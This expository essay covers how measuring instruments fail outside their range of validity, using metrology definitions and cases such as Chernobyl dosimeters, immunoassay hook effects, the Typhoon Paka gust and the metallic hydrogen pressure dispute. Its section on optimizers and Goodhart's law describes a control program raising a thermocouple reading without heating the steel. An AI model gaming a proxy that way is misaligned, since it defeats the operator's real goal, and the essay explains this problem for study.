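# Optimization that pushes a measuring instrument outside its range of validity

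## What a measuring instrument is valid for

A measuring instrument gives trustworthy readings only under certain conditions. A kitchen scale works up to a few kilograms on a level worktop. If someone overloads or tilts it, the display still shows a number, but the number no longer follows the weight. This seldom causes trouble, because people seldom use a kitchen scale in unusual conditions. It becomes a problem when a person or a machine has the job of making the reading as high, low or steady as possible. The search for such a reading can lead to conditions that nobody considered when testing the instrument. There, the reading may no longer match the quantity it is meant to measure, even though nobody has tampered with the instrument. Engineers and economists both run into this problem. AI researchers study it because they often build systems by training them to raise a score.

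An operator might tell a control program to make a furnace as hot as possible, as measured by a thermocouple. A thermocouple is a pair of wires of different metals, joined at one end. When the joined end is hotter than the far ends, a small voltage appears between the wires, and a meter converts the voltage into degrees. The program can open the fuel valve, move the burners and run the fans in the room. The operator wants hot steel, but the meter reading is the program's only measure of the temperature.

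### The terms

Metrology, the science of measurement, has agreed terms for the parts of this task. They are defined in OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the third edition of a dictionary maintained by eight international organizations through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). This was still the published edition in mid-2026. At JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), members agreed to hold a six-month vote on the final draft of a fourth edition, and the draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) was open for voting until 14 July.

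The *measurand* is the "quantity intended to be measured". To specify one, a person has to name the kind of quantity, the body that carries it, and the state that body is in. "How hot the furnace is" is not specific enough, because the flame, the gas, the brick and the steel all have different temperatures. If the measurand is the temperature at the centre of the steel, the thermocouple does not measure it directly. Its voltage depends on the temperature of its own junction, some way above the load, and the two temperatures agree only if the heat has spread evenly. OIML gives a simpler example. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C and the workshop is at 23 °C, even a flawless measurement gives the rod's length at 23 °C, and someone must correct it.

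The *reading* is the value that the instrument provides. Metrologists call it the indication.

*Calibration* relates an instrument's readings to known values, in two steps carried out "under specified conditions". First, a technician sets up known values and records the instrument's reading at each. For the thermocouple, this might mean heating it in a test furnace beside a reference thermometer and recording its voltage at 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 °C. The technician then uses these pairs to convert voltages into temperatures. A calibration diagram shows the relation as a strip rather than a line, because each reading corresponds to a range of possible temperatures. The width of that range is the instrument's uncertainty. The calibration gives no direct evidence of how the thermocouple behaves at 1,200 °C, or when its wires are five years older.

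Room temperature also affects a thermocouple's reading, because the voltage depends on how much hotter the junction is than the far ends of the wires, at the meter's terminals. The temperature of the terminals is an *influence quantity*, a quantity other than the measurand that affects the reading. OIML's stricter wording says that an influence quantity does not affect the quantity actually measured, but affects the relation between the indication and the measurement result. Cooling the terminals changes the number on the meter without changing the temperature of the steel. The vocabulary's examples include the frequency of an alternating current when an ammeter is measuring its amplitude, and bilirubin in blood plasma when a laboratory is measuring haemoglobin. The temperature of a micrometer is an influence quantity, but the temperature of the rod in its jaws is not, because the rod's temperature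 can be part of what defines the measurand.

No reading is exact, so a measurement result normally includes a *measurement uncertainty*, a non-negative number that describes the spread of values that could be attributed to the measurand, "based on the information used". An uncertainty of 10 °C might mean that the steel is within 10 °C of the stated temperature with 95 percent probability. *Error* is the measured value minus a reference value. The technician knows the error during calibration, when there is a reference thermometer to compare against. The working furnace has no reference thermometer, so the size of the error is unknown and people have to rely on the uncertainty. The uncertainty is only as good as the information behind it, so the ±10 °C on a data sheet may no longer hold when the terminals freeze.

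Metrologists do not fully agree on how to define uncertainty. According to JCGM's minutes, one proposal for the fourth edition would have defined it as the doubt that remains about the measurand's value after measurement, rather than as a number. Of about 450 people who responded at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification, and the drafters kept the old definition. The choice makes little difference for the furnace, because under either definition uncertainty describes what the measurer has grounds to believe, and those grounds were gathered under particular conditions.

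### Performing as designed and surviving undamaged

JCGM defines the *measuring interval* as the "set of values of quantities of the same kind" that an instrument can measure "with specified instrumental measurement uncertainty, under defined conditions". Suppose the thermocouple's measuring interval is 0 to 1,100 °C, at ±10 °C. A user who needs ±2 °C may get a shorter interval from the same instrument. The measuring interval differs from the *indication interval*, which is the range of numbers the instrument can show. A four-digit display can run up to 9,999, so it can show readings above 1,100 °C, outside the interval where the instrument is specified to be accurate to ±10 °C.

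The measuring interval covers only the quantity being measured. All other requirements fall under the phrase "under defined conditions", which two further definitions explain. A *rated operating condition* is one that "must be fulfilled during measurement" for the instrument to "perform as designed". JCGM notes that such conditions generally specify intervals for the quantity being measured and for any influence quantity. For the thermocouple, these might be 0 to 1,100 °C for the steel and 20 to 30 °C for the terminals.

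A *limiting operating condition* is more extreme than a rated one. The instrument must withstand it without damage and still have its specified properties when it later works under rated conditions again. For example, the terminals might be rated for 20 to 30 °C, with limits of −20 °C and 70 °C. The maker then guarantees that the instrument will survive at 70 °C and perform as designed once it is back at 25 °C, but does not guarantee the reading it gives at 70 °C. Between 30 and 70 °C, and between −20 and 20 °C, the instrument is undamaged but its readings have no guarantee. A technician who later inspects the thermocouple in the laboratory will find it in good order, so the inspection cannot show whether those readings were accurate. Beyond the limiting conditions, the instrument may suffer lasting damage, which would put even its readings under rated conditions in doubt.

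Other entries in the vocabulary add conditions that are easier to forget. A sensor needs time to settle after an abrupt change, so the speed of heating matters as well as the temperature. An instrument's readings also drift as its own properties change, even when the measurand and all recognized influence quantities stay the same, so a calibration becomes less reliable over time. Validation, in OIML's sense, is always for a particular use. OIML's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which can also be validated for human serum. Until it is, good results in water don't show that the procedure works for serum.

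### The range of validity as a region

The *range of validity* is the set of conditions, covering the measurand and all influence quantities, in which the reading tracks the measurand within a stated uncertainty. The third edition has no entry under that name, but it defines the component concepts. With a single influence quantity, the range is an area on a graph, with the temperature of the steel on one axis and the temperature of the terminals on the other. The data sheet specifies a rectangle on this graph. Each further influence quantity adds a dimension.

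The true region of validity need not be a box. An instrument may work with warm terminals at 300 °C and fail with the same terminals at 1,100 °C. It may well also work somewhat past the printed limits, because makers like to leave a margin. The box on the data sheet is the part of the region that somebody has checked or is willing to guarantee.

An influence quantity can take an instrument outside this region even when the measurand stays within its normal range. Suppose the steel is at 800 °C and the maker of a simple meter set it to add a fixed 25 °C for the terminals. On a winter night someone leaves a loading door open, and the terminals fall to 0 °C. The voltage now corresponds to a difference of 800 degrees instead of 775. The meter still adds 25 °C, so it displays about 825 °C, although the furnace is no hotter than before. A supervisor who checks only that the reading lies between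 0 and 1,100 °C will miss the error, because 825 °C is an ordinary reading for a furnace.

Better meters measure the temperature at the terminals with a second sensor and correct for it. The terminal temperature becomes an input to what metrologists call the measurement model, the equation that relates the measurand to every other quantity known to be involved. This makes the meter valid over a wider range of terminal temperatures, within the limits of the second sensor's own validity. The meter still doesn't correct for quantities missing from the equation.

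Some notation makes all this easier to handle.

- *s* is the state of the world, or as much of it as matters: the steel, the flame, the terminals, the age of the wires.
- *Q(s)* is the value of the measurand in that state.
- *R(s)* is the reading in that state.
- *R(s) − Q(s)* is the error.
- *D* is the valid region, the set of states that lie in the range of validity.

If we treat the stated uncertainty *U* as a firm limit for simplicity, then |*R(s) − Q(s)*| ≤ *U* for every state *s* in *D*. *D* has to be a region rather than a collection of points where the instrument happens to be right. A stopped clock, for example, is exactly right twice a day but can't be used to tell the time.

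Inside *D*, going by the reading is fairly safe. Each reading is off by at most *U*, so if one state reads more than 2*U* higher than another, it really is hotter. Now let *s₁* be the state in *D* with the highest reading, and *s₂* the state in *D* with the highest temperature. Then

*Q(s₁)* ≥ *R(s₁)* − *U* ≥ *R(s₂)* − *U* ≥ *Q(s₂)* − 2*U*.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that *s₁* has the highest reading. If *U* is 10 °C, a program that maximizes the reading within *D* gets steel at most 20 °C cooler than the hottest possible there. Outside *D* the first step fails, and the definition of *D* provides no replacement for it.

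Writing *Q* and *R* as two separate functions assumes that the steel has a temperature regardless of what the meter shows. Realists about measurement, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, hold that to measure is to estimate properties that exist independently of minds. Operationalists hold that the operations of measuring shape what a quantity term means, and a strict operationalist would have more trouble saying what *Q(s)* is where those operations no longer work as usual.

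### Optimizers, proxies and procedures as tasks

An *optimizer* is any process that searches for conditions or actions that score well on an objective. Examples are the furnace program, an engineer who turns dials until the manager is happy, and the training of a neural network, which gradually adjusts many numbers to raise a score. An optimizer does not need to understand what the score is for. A program that tries every fan setting and keeps the one with the highest reading may raise the display by 25 degrees while leaving the room freezing, even if its code contains nothing about terminals. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want, as *R* is for *Q*. People usually choose a proxy because it has tracked the goal in the past. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, warns that the proxy may stop tracking the goal once somebody acts on it. Goodhart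 was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down when the authorities used them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Researchers commonly distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. The one closest to leaving the range of validity is *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection on a proxy reaches a region where its earlier relation to the goal no longer holds.

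Despite that warning, there is a decent reason to define an AI system's task by a measurement procedure. Someone who wants a pleasant office would like to ask for a comfortable one, but nobody can write down the concept "comfortable" for the machine. People apply it by feel, disagree about it, and often cannot say beforehand what they would think of a room at 24 °C with a strong draught. "Useful" is even harder to define. An instruction such as "keep the reading of the sensor on the north wall between 20 and 22" names a place, a device and two numbers. An engineer can spell it out in physical terms, and two people can check whether the machine complied without first agreeing on what comfort is. This appeals to a designer who suspects that a machine has learned something near the human concept but not quite the same. Present-day language models handle words like "comfortable" well in conversation,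 but a developer who trains a system to raise a score still needs some procedure to produce that score.

Measurement, as OIML describes it, presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated system that follows the procedure, including the measurement conditions. A technician routinely keeps to those conditions, and on finding the terminals frozen will shut the door and wait before writing anything down. The objective "make the reading as high as possible" includes only the number from the last line of the procedure and omits the rest. An engineer can specify *R(s)* without using any human concepts. *D* is harder to specify because, although a list of intervals is physical enough, somebody has to know which quantities belong on the list.

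## How readings go wrong outside the range of validity

One way to find out which quantities belong on the list is to study how instruments fail. Most physical failures come down to saturation, fold-back, interference or damage. In *saturation*, the measurand *Q* keeps rising while the reading *R* stays where it is. In *fold-back*, *R* falls while *Q* rises. *Interference* moves *R* while *Q* stays the same, because some influence quantity has changed. *Damage* changes the instrument itself, so that it gives a different reading from then on in the same conditions. (An instrument can also respond smoothly at levels where nobody has checked the conversion from signal to reading, which is the separate problem of extrapolated calibration.)

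### Saturation

Every instrument has some part with a physical limit. A needle hits its stop, a spring bottoms out, and an amplifier running on a 5-volt supply cannot put out 6 volts. When the measured quantity rises past that limit, the reading stays near its maximum, so it is too low, and the error grows as the quantity rises further. At the bottom of the scale, an instrument that cannot go below some value reads too high.

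Saturation is sometimes easy to see. On 2 April 1973, an anemometer on Cannon Mountain in New Hampshire recorded a wind speed of 199.5 mph for three seconds. According to Weather Underground's *The highest anemometer measured wind speeds on earth* (2020), this was the most the instrument could register, and the wind probably passed 200 mph. Wind speed normally fluctuates, so a constant reading at the top of the scale strongly suggests saturation. The gust is still listed among the ten highest on record as 199.5 mph, although "at least 199.5" would be more accurate.

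Other instruments have a less abrupt upper limit. A Geiger counter contains a gas-filled tube under high voltage. When a particle of radiation knocks electrons off some of the gas atoms, the voltage multiplies them into an avalanche, and the electronics count one pulse. The tube then cannot produce another countable pulse for a short interval called the *dead time*, written τ. For a Geiger tube, 100 microseconds is a reasonable figure.

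Let *n* be the true rate, meaning the number of particles per second that the counter would record if it had no dead time, and let *m* be the rate it actually counts. In the simplest kind of counter, a particle that arrives during the dead time has no effect at all. Each second the counter records *m* particles and is dead for τ after each of them, so it is dead for a fraction *m*τ of the time and live for the remaining 1 − *m*τ. It counts only the particles that arrive while it is live:

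*m* = *n*(1 − *m*τ), which rearranges to *m* = *n*/(1 + *n*τ).

When the true rate *n* is low, *n*τ is tiny and the measured rate *m* almost equals *n*. As *n* grows without limit, *m* approaches 1/τ, which is 10,000 counts per second for a dead time τ of 100 microseconds. The reading never quite reaches this limit, so the needle need not be pinned at the top of its scale.

In principle an engineer can undo the loss by solving for the true rate, *n* = *m*/(1 − *m*τ). This stops working near the ceiling, where *m*τ is so close to 1 that a small error in either *m* or τ greatly changes the result. A count of 9,900 per second corresponds to a true rate of 990,000, but a count of 9,950, about half a percent higher, corresponds to 1,990,000. If τ is really 99 microseconds rather than 100, the count of 9,900 corresponds to about 497,000. The formula is still correct, but the reading no longer contains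 enough information to determine the true rate.

### The dosimeters at Chernobyl

After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986, the staff needed to know how strong the radiation was. Memorial University's *Deaths due to radiation exposure during Chernobyl Disaster* estimates the level inside the reactor building at 5.6 roentgens per second, or about 20,000 per hour (the roentgen is an older unit of radiation exposure). At that level, an unprotected worker would receive in under two minutes a dose that kills half of the people exposed to it. The ordinary counters could measure only up to about 0.001 roentgens per second.

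According to *Actual radiation levels on Chernobyl Nuclear Plant*, an unsigned online account, the plant had a dosimeter that could measure up to 1,000 roentgens per second, but it was buried under rubble in a collapsed part of the building, and another failed when somebody switched it on. Most of the other dosimeters went off scale, so the crew could tell from them only that the level was above 0.001 roentgens per second, or 3.6 per hour.

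At Chernobyl, people treated a lower limit on the radiation level as a measurement. Memorial University calculates that the readings were too low by a factor of more than 5,000. Aleksandr Akimov, the reactor crew chief, took them to mean that the reactor was still intact.

Anyone looking at one of the meters could see the warning, because the needle was at the end of its scale. Someone who was told only "3.6 roentgens per hour" over the telephone could not distinguish it from any other reading.

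A Soviet report dated 1 May 1986, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, gives the radiation in the disaster zone as up to 1,000 microroentgens per second. That equals 0.001 roentgens per second, the top of the ordinary counters' scale. The report also gives 200 roentgens per hour above the reactor, about 55 times as much, so at least one of its figures came from an instrument or method with a longer range. The 1,000 could therefore be either the actual maximum level or the counters' limit, still being reported five days later, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

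### Fold-back

Some counters behave worse than the simple formula suggests, because a particle that arrives while the counter is dead restarts the dead time, even though it is not recorded. Such a counter records a particle only if no other particle arrived during the τ before it.

To find how often that happens, cut the interval τ into *k* tiny slices. Particles from a radioactive source arrive independently of each other, so each slice contains an arrival with probability *n*τ/*k*, and all of them are empty with probability (1 − *n*τ/*k*)^*k*. As the slices become finer, this approaches exp(−*n*τ). The counted rate is the true rate times this probability:

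*m* = *n*·exp(−*n*τ).

The slope of the curve is exp(−*n*τ)·(1 − *n*τ), which is positive while *n* is below 1/τ and negative above it. So the recorded count rate rises to a peak at *n* = 1/τ and then falls back towards zero as the radiation gets stronger. With a dead time τ of 100 microseconds, the peak comes at a true rate *n* of 10,000 per second, where the counter records about 3,679 per second.

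| True rate *n* (per second) | Count if lost particles have no effect | Count if lost particles restart the dead time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 905 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 |
| 50,000 | 8,333 | 337 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 4.5 |

At low rates the two kinds of counter give almost the same readings, so a technician who calibrates with weak sources could not tell which kind they have. At a true rate of 50,000 per second, the second counter records about 337 per second, the same as at a true rate of about 349. At 200,000 per second it would record roughly one count every 40 minutes, and a person listening for clicks would think the room was safe. Real counters often fall between the two formulas.

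A reading of 337 looks normal because it is steady, well below the peak, and on a part of the scale where the counter normally works. Anyone who applies the usual small correction for dead time will get 349 and accept it.

A second reading, taken farther from the source, can settle the matter, because a count that rises with distance means the counter has folded back. Suppose the source is small and the technician doubles the distance to it, which cuts the true rate to a quarter. If the true rate was 349, it is now about 87 and the count falls to about 86. If it was 50,000, it is now 12,500 and the count rises to about 3,580.

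Chemists call the same problem the *high-dose hook effect*. It occurs in immunoassays, laboratory tests that use antibodies to measure a substance such as a hormone. In a common design, the "sandwich" assay, one antibody is fixed to a solid surface and a second, carrying a label that glows or changes colour, floats in the liquid. A hormone molecule has a separate binding site for each antibody, and when it binds both, it attaches the label to the surface. The laboratory then washes away everything loose and measures the remaining label.

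With too much hormone, the two antibodies seldom meet on the same molecule. Some hormone molecules fill all the places on the surface, and others occupy nearly all the labelled antibodies, which the wash then removes. For a rough estimate of how quickly the signal drops, suppose that the antibodies bind tightly, that there is enough of each to bind an amount *A* of hormone, and that the sample contains an amount *H*. If *H* is less than *A*, every hormone molecule forms a sandwich and the signal is *H*. If *H* is greater than *A*, only a fraction *A*/*H* of the molecules sit on the surface, and only a fraction *A*/*H* carry a label. The number of sandwiches is then *H* × (*A*/*H*)², or *A*²/*H*, so doubling the hormone halves the signal.

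The effect matters in patients with a prolactinoma, a tumour of the pituitary gland that produces the hormone prolactin. *Giant pituitary prolactinoma with falsely low serum prolactin* (Barkan and Chandler, 1998) describes a patient whose prolactin reading was falsely low because of the hook effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *A* corresponds to 2,000 nanograms per millilitre and the patient's blood contains 40,000. The assay then reads 2,000²/40,000, or 100, which is above the normal level but modest for a very large tumour. A doctor may conclude that the tumour makes no prolactin and is only pressing on the stalk that joins the pituitary to the brain, which also raises prolactin a little. The patient may then have an operation, although drugs shrink most prolactinomas.

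The laboratory can check by diluting the blood a hundredfold. The sample now contains 400 nanograms per millilitre, the assay reads 400, and multiplying by 100 gives the true 40,000. If the blood had really contained 100, the diluted sample would have read 1. Dilution, like stepping back from the radioactive source, lowers the quantity being measured by a known factor, and a sound instrument's reading has to fall by the same factor. Some assays avoid the problem by washing away the surplus hormone before adding the labelled antibody.

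### Interference and damage

Saturation and fold-back occur at extreme values of the measurand, but interference can occur at any value. The furnace thermocouple's cold terminals, for example, added 25 degrees to an ordinary reading. The direction of the error depends on the physics of the instrument, so the same influence quantity can raise one sensor's reading and lower another's.

A *hot-film anemometer*, for instance, measures wind speed by how fast the wind cools an electrically heated metal film. Anything else that cools the film, such as water, should also register as wind. *The feasibility of using a hot-film anemometer in the rain* (1994) describes experiments in which single drops struck platinum-coated films in a controlled airflow. Each drop produced a spike that lasted 0.32 seconds on average. These spikes are visible in the full record, and the researchers wrote a filter that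 removed them. They estimated that filtering would lose at most 1.7 percent of the record in rain of under 30 mm an hour. But someone who has only a single number from the record, such as its maximum, cannot tell whether it came from a gust or a drop.

The drops also damaged the films, changing their calibration slightly but permanently, and the researchers tried a Teflon coating as a remedy. Unlike the other failures, damage lasts after the conditions return to normal, so a technician can find it by testing the instrument later.

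Partial damage is harder to notice than total failure, which leaves the record blank. A worn bearing slows an anemometer's cups and makes the wind look weaker, while a loose connection can add electrical noise that looks like gusts. The best evidence of a fault is often another reading that does not fit. In February 2020, a station on Kirkwood Mountain in California recorded a gust of 209 mph. According to Weather Underground, the National Weather Service doubted it partly because the same station was showing 92 percent humidity, which seemed wrong for such a strong wind.

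### Typhoon Paka

On 16 December 1997, Typhoon Paka passed over the northern part of Guam, an American island in the western Pacific. At 4:31 p.m., the weather station at Andersen Air Force Base, at the island's northern end, reported a north-northwest wind of 84 knots with a gust of 205 knots, heavy rain and no visibility. A forum user later reposted the station's routine coded message (senorpepr, 2004, in *STY Paka Obs*).

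A gust of 205 knots is 236 mph. The record at the time was 231 mph, measured by observers on Mount Washington in New Hampshire in 1934. Within days, The Spokesman-Review reported the record as broken in *Mountain's Wind Record Bows To Typhoon's 236 Mph Gust*.

The sensor was an FMQ-13, a hot-film anemometer. It has two heated platinum elements at right angles, sampled once a second, and a listed wind-speed range of 0 to 150 knots, according to LogiQuest Lite, a commercial copy of the US federal supply catalogue. The reported gust was 55 knots above the top of that range. The National Weather Service's review of the storm, *Service Assessment Super Typhoon Paka December 2 thru 21, 1997* (Hagemeyer, 1998), noted that the air force used such sensors to support take-offs and landings, and that they were not designed for super typhoons.

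Other anemometers on the island might have confirmed or refuted the gust, but most of them failed during the storm:

- The automatic station at the international airport lost power shortly before 6 pm, and the wind destroyed a second anemometer there within the next hour or so.
- The typhoon warning centre's own instrument on Nimitz Hill failed at 103 knots, before the eyewall (the ring of strongest wind) arrived.
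- At Apra Harbor, on the west coast, the sensor on the tide gauge failed after 8 pm and a second one nearby after 10:50 pm.
- The FMQ-13 itself went dead when wind-driven rain put its generator out of action.
- The weather radar stopped sending data after 5:21 pm.

An inexpensive amateur station at a communications company, with its own backup power, recorded the whole storm, but a neighbouring building blocked the wind for about two hours.

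The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sent two meteorologists and a civil engineer to find out what had happened and, among other tasks, to judge the Andersen gust (Houston, Forbes and Chiu, 2002, *Impacts of Super Typhoon Paka's (1997) Winds on Guam*). They visited the wind sites, compared the surviving records and surveyed the damage from the ground and the air.

One simple test of a gust reading is its ratio to the sustained wind, which is the average over a minute. In the *1997 Annual Tropical Cyclone Report*, the yearly review by the military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center, Dillon and Andrews (1997) expected gusts of 1.20 to 1.25 times the sustained wind over water and about 1.6 times over land. At Apra Harbor the sustained wind was 100 knots and the gust was 149, a ratio of 1.49, which they found plausible. They rejected the gust reading of about 205 knots at Andersen,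 which was 2.14 times the highest sustained wind there, 96 knots. A ratio of 1.6 would have given gusts of about 154 knots.

The test shows that the two readings are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. At the University of Guam, an anemometer also recorded gusts of 1.7 to more than 3 times the sustained wind. When the NOAA team visited a week later, its cups were still in a fresh breeze. The team suspected that the cups had turned too slowly during the storm, which would have made the sustained wind reading too low, and accepted the gusts as reasonable. High ratios can also be genuine. On Barrow Island, Australia, in 1996, an anemometer recorded a gust of 253 mph in a cyclone with sustained winds of about 140 mph. According to Weather Underground, the instrument passed testing in Europe, and a committee of the World Meteorological Organization accepted the gust. The usual explanation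 is that a small, tornado-like vortex crossed the site.

The radar gave an independent check on the 205-knot gust reading. Guard and Lander, in *The Maximum Winds on Guam During Super Typhoon Paka*, report a peak of 138 knots at about 1,000 feet over the channel north of the island. Dillon and Andrews report 144 knots at 2,000 feet in the last scan, 50 minutes after the gust. Both speeds are far below 205 knots, but a radar averages the wind over an area and could miss a very brief, local gust.

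The fallen trees were harder to reconcile with a 205-knot gust. Because a typhoon rotates, the wind on Guam blew first from the north and west and then, after the centre had passed, from the south and southwest. The 205-knot gust was recorded during the first wind, yet Guard and Lander found that more than 90 percent of the fallen trees had come down in the second, even at Andersen. If the strongest gust ever recorded had crossed the base from the northwest, it should have knocked down many trees before the wind turned. Hagemeyer also has a photograph from just southwest of the base, where the concrete poles and most of the palms survived with little damage.

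In February 1998 the NOAA team announced that it considered the gust unreliable, based on the site's whole wind record, radar data, a site survey and the damage. Mount Washington regained the record but later lost it to the Barrow Island gust.

The true peak on Guam is less certain. Dillon and Andrews estimated 160 knots by taking the highest gust at Apra Harbor, 149 knots, and adding about 10 because the amateur station had recorded a stronger second wind. But the Apra Harbor sensor failed as the wind turned, and the NOAA team thought some of the gusts it recorded were too high to be real, perhaps because of electrical noise as the storm tore the instrument apart.

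Nobody has settled why the Andersen sensor read high. Heavy rain is a good candidate, because drops on a hot film cause brief spikes. A spike of a third of a second could easily coincide with one of the sensor's once-a-second samples and set the maximum, while barely changing a one-minute average. That would explain why the sustained wind was plausible but the gust was not. *On the use of hot-wire anemometers for turbulence measurements in clouds* (2007), which covers experiments with a closely related sensor, reports that the fraction of time affected by droplets grows with the amount of water in the air multiplied by the speed of the flow, both of which are high in a typhoon. However, those experiments went up to only 16 metres per second, and the 1994 ones to 5, whereas Paka's winds at Andersen were above 40. The power supply was about to fail, so electrical trouble is another possibility.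 The conversion from cooling to wind speed may also have been wrong above 150 knots. More than one of these could have contributed.

### The failures compared

| Failure | Direction of the error | Visible sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Too low at the top of the scale, too high at the bottom | Often a flat reading at the limit, but the sign is lost when someone passes on only the number | Cannon Mountain anemometer, Chernobyl dosimeters |
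| Fold-back | Too low, and lower still as the measurand rises | None in a single reading; the reading may rise when someone reduces the measurand | Geiger counter in a strong field, hook effect |
| Interference | Either way | Usually none; sometimes spikes, or a conflict with another sensor | Thermocouple with cold terminals, drops on a hot film |
| Partial damage | Either way | Often none at the time; a later inspection may find it | University of Guam anemometer (sustained wind probably too low) |
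| Complete failure | No reading | A blank record | Guam airport station |
| Cause unknown | Too high | A value above the listed range and out of proportion to the sustained wind | 205-knot gust at Andersen |

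## Extrapolated calibration and the record-pressure dispute

The listed range of the Andersen anemometer ended at 150 knots. Even with a dry film and steady power, the sensor could have been wrong at 205 knots, because an accurate reading depends on knowing how much a wind of that speed cools the film. *Extrapolated calibration* is the use of a calibration curve beyond the values at which it has been checked. The instrument may work perfectly and its signal may rise smoothly, but beyond those values the formula that turns the signal into a reading is a guess.

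The size of the resulting error is usually unknown, because anyone who had a reliable reference at the higher value would have used it in the calibration. One exception comes from high-pressure physics. In 2017 two physicists reported a record pressure based on an extrapolated calibration curve, and six years later another team tested the curve to nearly that pressure.

### How physicists infer the pressure

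A diamond anvil cell squeezes a sample between the flattened tips of two diamonds, while a gasket, a thin metal sheet with a hole in it, holds the sample in place. The tips are often about 30 micrometres across, so a moderate force produces an enormous pressure. Physicists measure this pressure in gigapascals (GPa). One GPa is about 10,000 atmospheres, and the pressure at the centre of the Earth is roughly 360 GPa.

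Experimenters determine the pressure on the sample by measuring something in the cell that changes with pressure. They can't get it by dividing the force by the area of the tips, because the gasket carries part of the load and the diamonds deform. *Universal diamond edge Raman scale to 0.5 terapascal* (Eremets, Minkov and colleagues, 2023) describes three main methods of measuring pressure.

The most direct way to measure the pressure uses a speck of metal such as gold. X-rays show how far apart the metal's atoms are, and so how much it has shrunk. The metal's equation of state, which relates volume to pressure, then gives the pressure. Physicists have worked out this relation for gold and platinum up to 1,000 GPa by compressing the metals very quickly. The method needs a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays, and the X-rays can break the anvils.

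A grain of ruby is a more convenient pressure gauge. It glows under a laser, and the colour of the glow shifts with pressure. Researchers have calibrated the shift against metals up to 156 GPa, but above about 200 GPa the glow is too weak to use.

At higher pressures the diamond anvils themselves can serve as the gauge. When laser light scatters from a crystal, a little of it loses energy to the vibrations of the atoms. This is called Raman scattering, and the energy lost gives the frequency of the vibration, which is 1,332.5 cm⁻¹ in unstressed diamond and higher in squeezed diamond. Because the laser passes through the whole anvil, the spectrum shows a broad band, with relaxed diamond at the low end and the most stressed diamond, next to the sample, at the high end. The upper edge of the band therefore rises with the pressure on the sample.

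No theory yet gives the exact relation between the edge and the pressure, so physicists have to find it by experiment. Akahama and Kawamura (2006), in *Pressure calibration of diamond anvil Raman gauge to 310 GPa*, compared the edge with the volume of platinum. In 2010 they published a new scale with data up to 410 GPa. At 400 GPa, it differed by about 10 percent from the extrapolated 2006 curve.

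### The claim of 495 GPa

In 1935 Eugene Wigner and Hillard Huntington predicted that solid hydrogen would become a metal at a pressure of 25 GPa. The figure was far too low because they had extrapolated from zero pressure, assuming that hydrogen stays as easy to compress as it is there. Modern calculations put the change at roughly 400 to 500 GPa or higher.

Dias and Silvera (2017), in *Observation of the Wigner-Huntington transition to metallic hydrogen*, reported that they had reached it at 495 GPa. Their sample had gone from transparent to black to shiny as they tightened the screw that loads the cell. They used four methods to follow the pressure:

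- A ruby grain gave the pressure up to about 88 GPa.
- The infrared frequency that hydrogen molecules absorb, which another group had calibrated, gave it up to 335 GPa.
- Above 335 GPa they counted turns of the screw. Pressure had risen in a straight line with the turns so far, and they extended the line.
- At the very end they took one Raman spectrum of the diamond and found the edge at 2,034 per centimetre.

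The diamond Raman edge at 2,034 cm⁻¹ lay beyond the calibration data for both the 2006 and 2010 pressure scales. Extrapolation gave 495 GPa on the 2006 scale and 590 GPa on the 2010 scale. Dias and Silvera chose the 2006 scale because extrapolating the linear relationship between pressure and load-screw rotation gave about 490 GPa at the same point. Their stated uncertainty of 13 GPa excluded what they called a potentially large systematic uncertainty in the pressure.

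Loubeyre, Occelli and Dumas (2017), in *Comment on: Observation of the Wigner-Huntington transition to metallic hydrogen*, argued that the true maximum pressure was about 340 GPa. In four experiments, they had measured hydrogen's infrared frequency together with the diamond edge, and they found lower pressures than Dias and Silvera for the same frequency. They had also seen hydrogen turn black at about 300 GPa, whereas Dias and Silvera reported about 400. When they corrected the pressures, the line of pressure against load was no longer straight but flattened towards the end, as it did in their own cells. Their estimate also agreed with a rule of thumb that the highest pressure an anvil can reach, in GPa, is about 1,856 divided by the square root of its tip diameter in micrometres, which gives 339 GPa for a tip of 30. They added that nobody had tested whether the peak at 2,034 came from the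 diamond tip, for example by moving the laser across the tip and watching the peak shift.

Goncharov and Struzhkin (2017) attacked the straight line more bluntly, calling such lines "totally unrealistic" in a comment on the paper. They also argued from the amount of blue light returning through the diamond that the pressure might have been below 230 GPa. Liu, Dalladay-Simpson and colleagues (2018), in another comment, drew on about 120 hydrogen experiments, in which 30-micrometre tips reached about 315 GPa one time in five. They suspected that the hydrogen had leaked out, leaving shiny gasket metal between the anvils. They also objected that the calibration methods did not overlap, a requirement that Percy Bridgman, the pioneer of high-pressure physics, had already faced with his own gauges. This last objection is a little too harsh on the screw line, which rested on ruby and infrared measurements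 up to 335 GPa. But the only check on the final diamond reading was the extended part of that line.

Silvera and Dias (2017) replied in *Response to critiques on Observation of the Wigner-Huntington transition to metallic hydrogen* that no metrological standard exists for pressure in these cells and that their paper had said so. They had avoided checking the pressure with a laser along the way because laser light can shatter highly stressed diamonds, which might have kept them from reaching the final pressure. Their worry was reasonable, because when they later shone less than a milliwatt of laser light on the diamonds to measure the pressure again, the diamonds failed at once and they lost the sample.

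Some of Silvera and Dias's other answers were good too. Several groups had seen transparent hydrogen well above 300 GPa, one of them at 342 GPa with an X-ray measurement, so the point where hydrogen turns black was a poor basis for correcting anyone's pressures. Silvera and Dias had also measured the screw line afresh in each run, in a cell built differently from Loubeyre's. When they extended Loubeyre's infrared curve down to 150 GPa, it missed the accepted frequency by about 90 cm⁻¹, although this test also extrapolated a curve beyond its data. Their case against the rule of thumb was weaker. They listed seven experiments that had exceeded its limit, but Dias had led four of them, including the disputed run. In *Comment on: Observation of a first order phase transition to metal hydrogen near 425 GPa*, Silvera and Dias (2019) still regarded the result as established.

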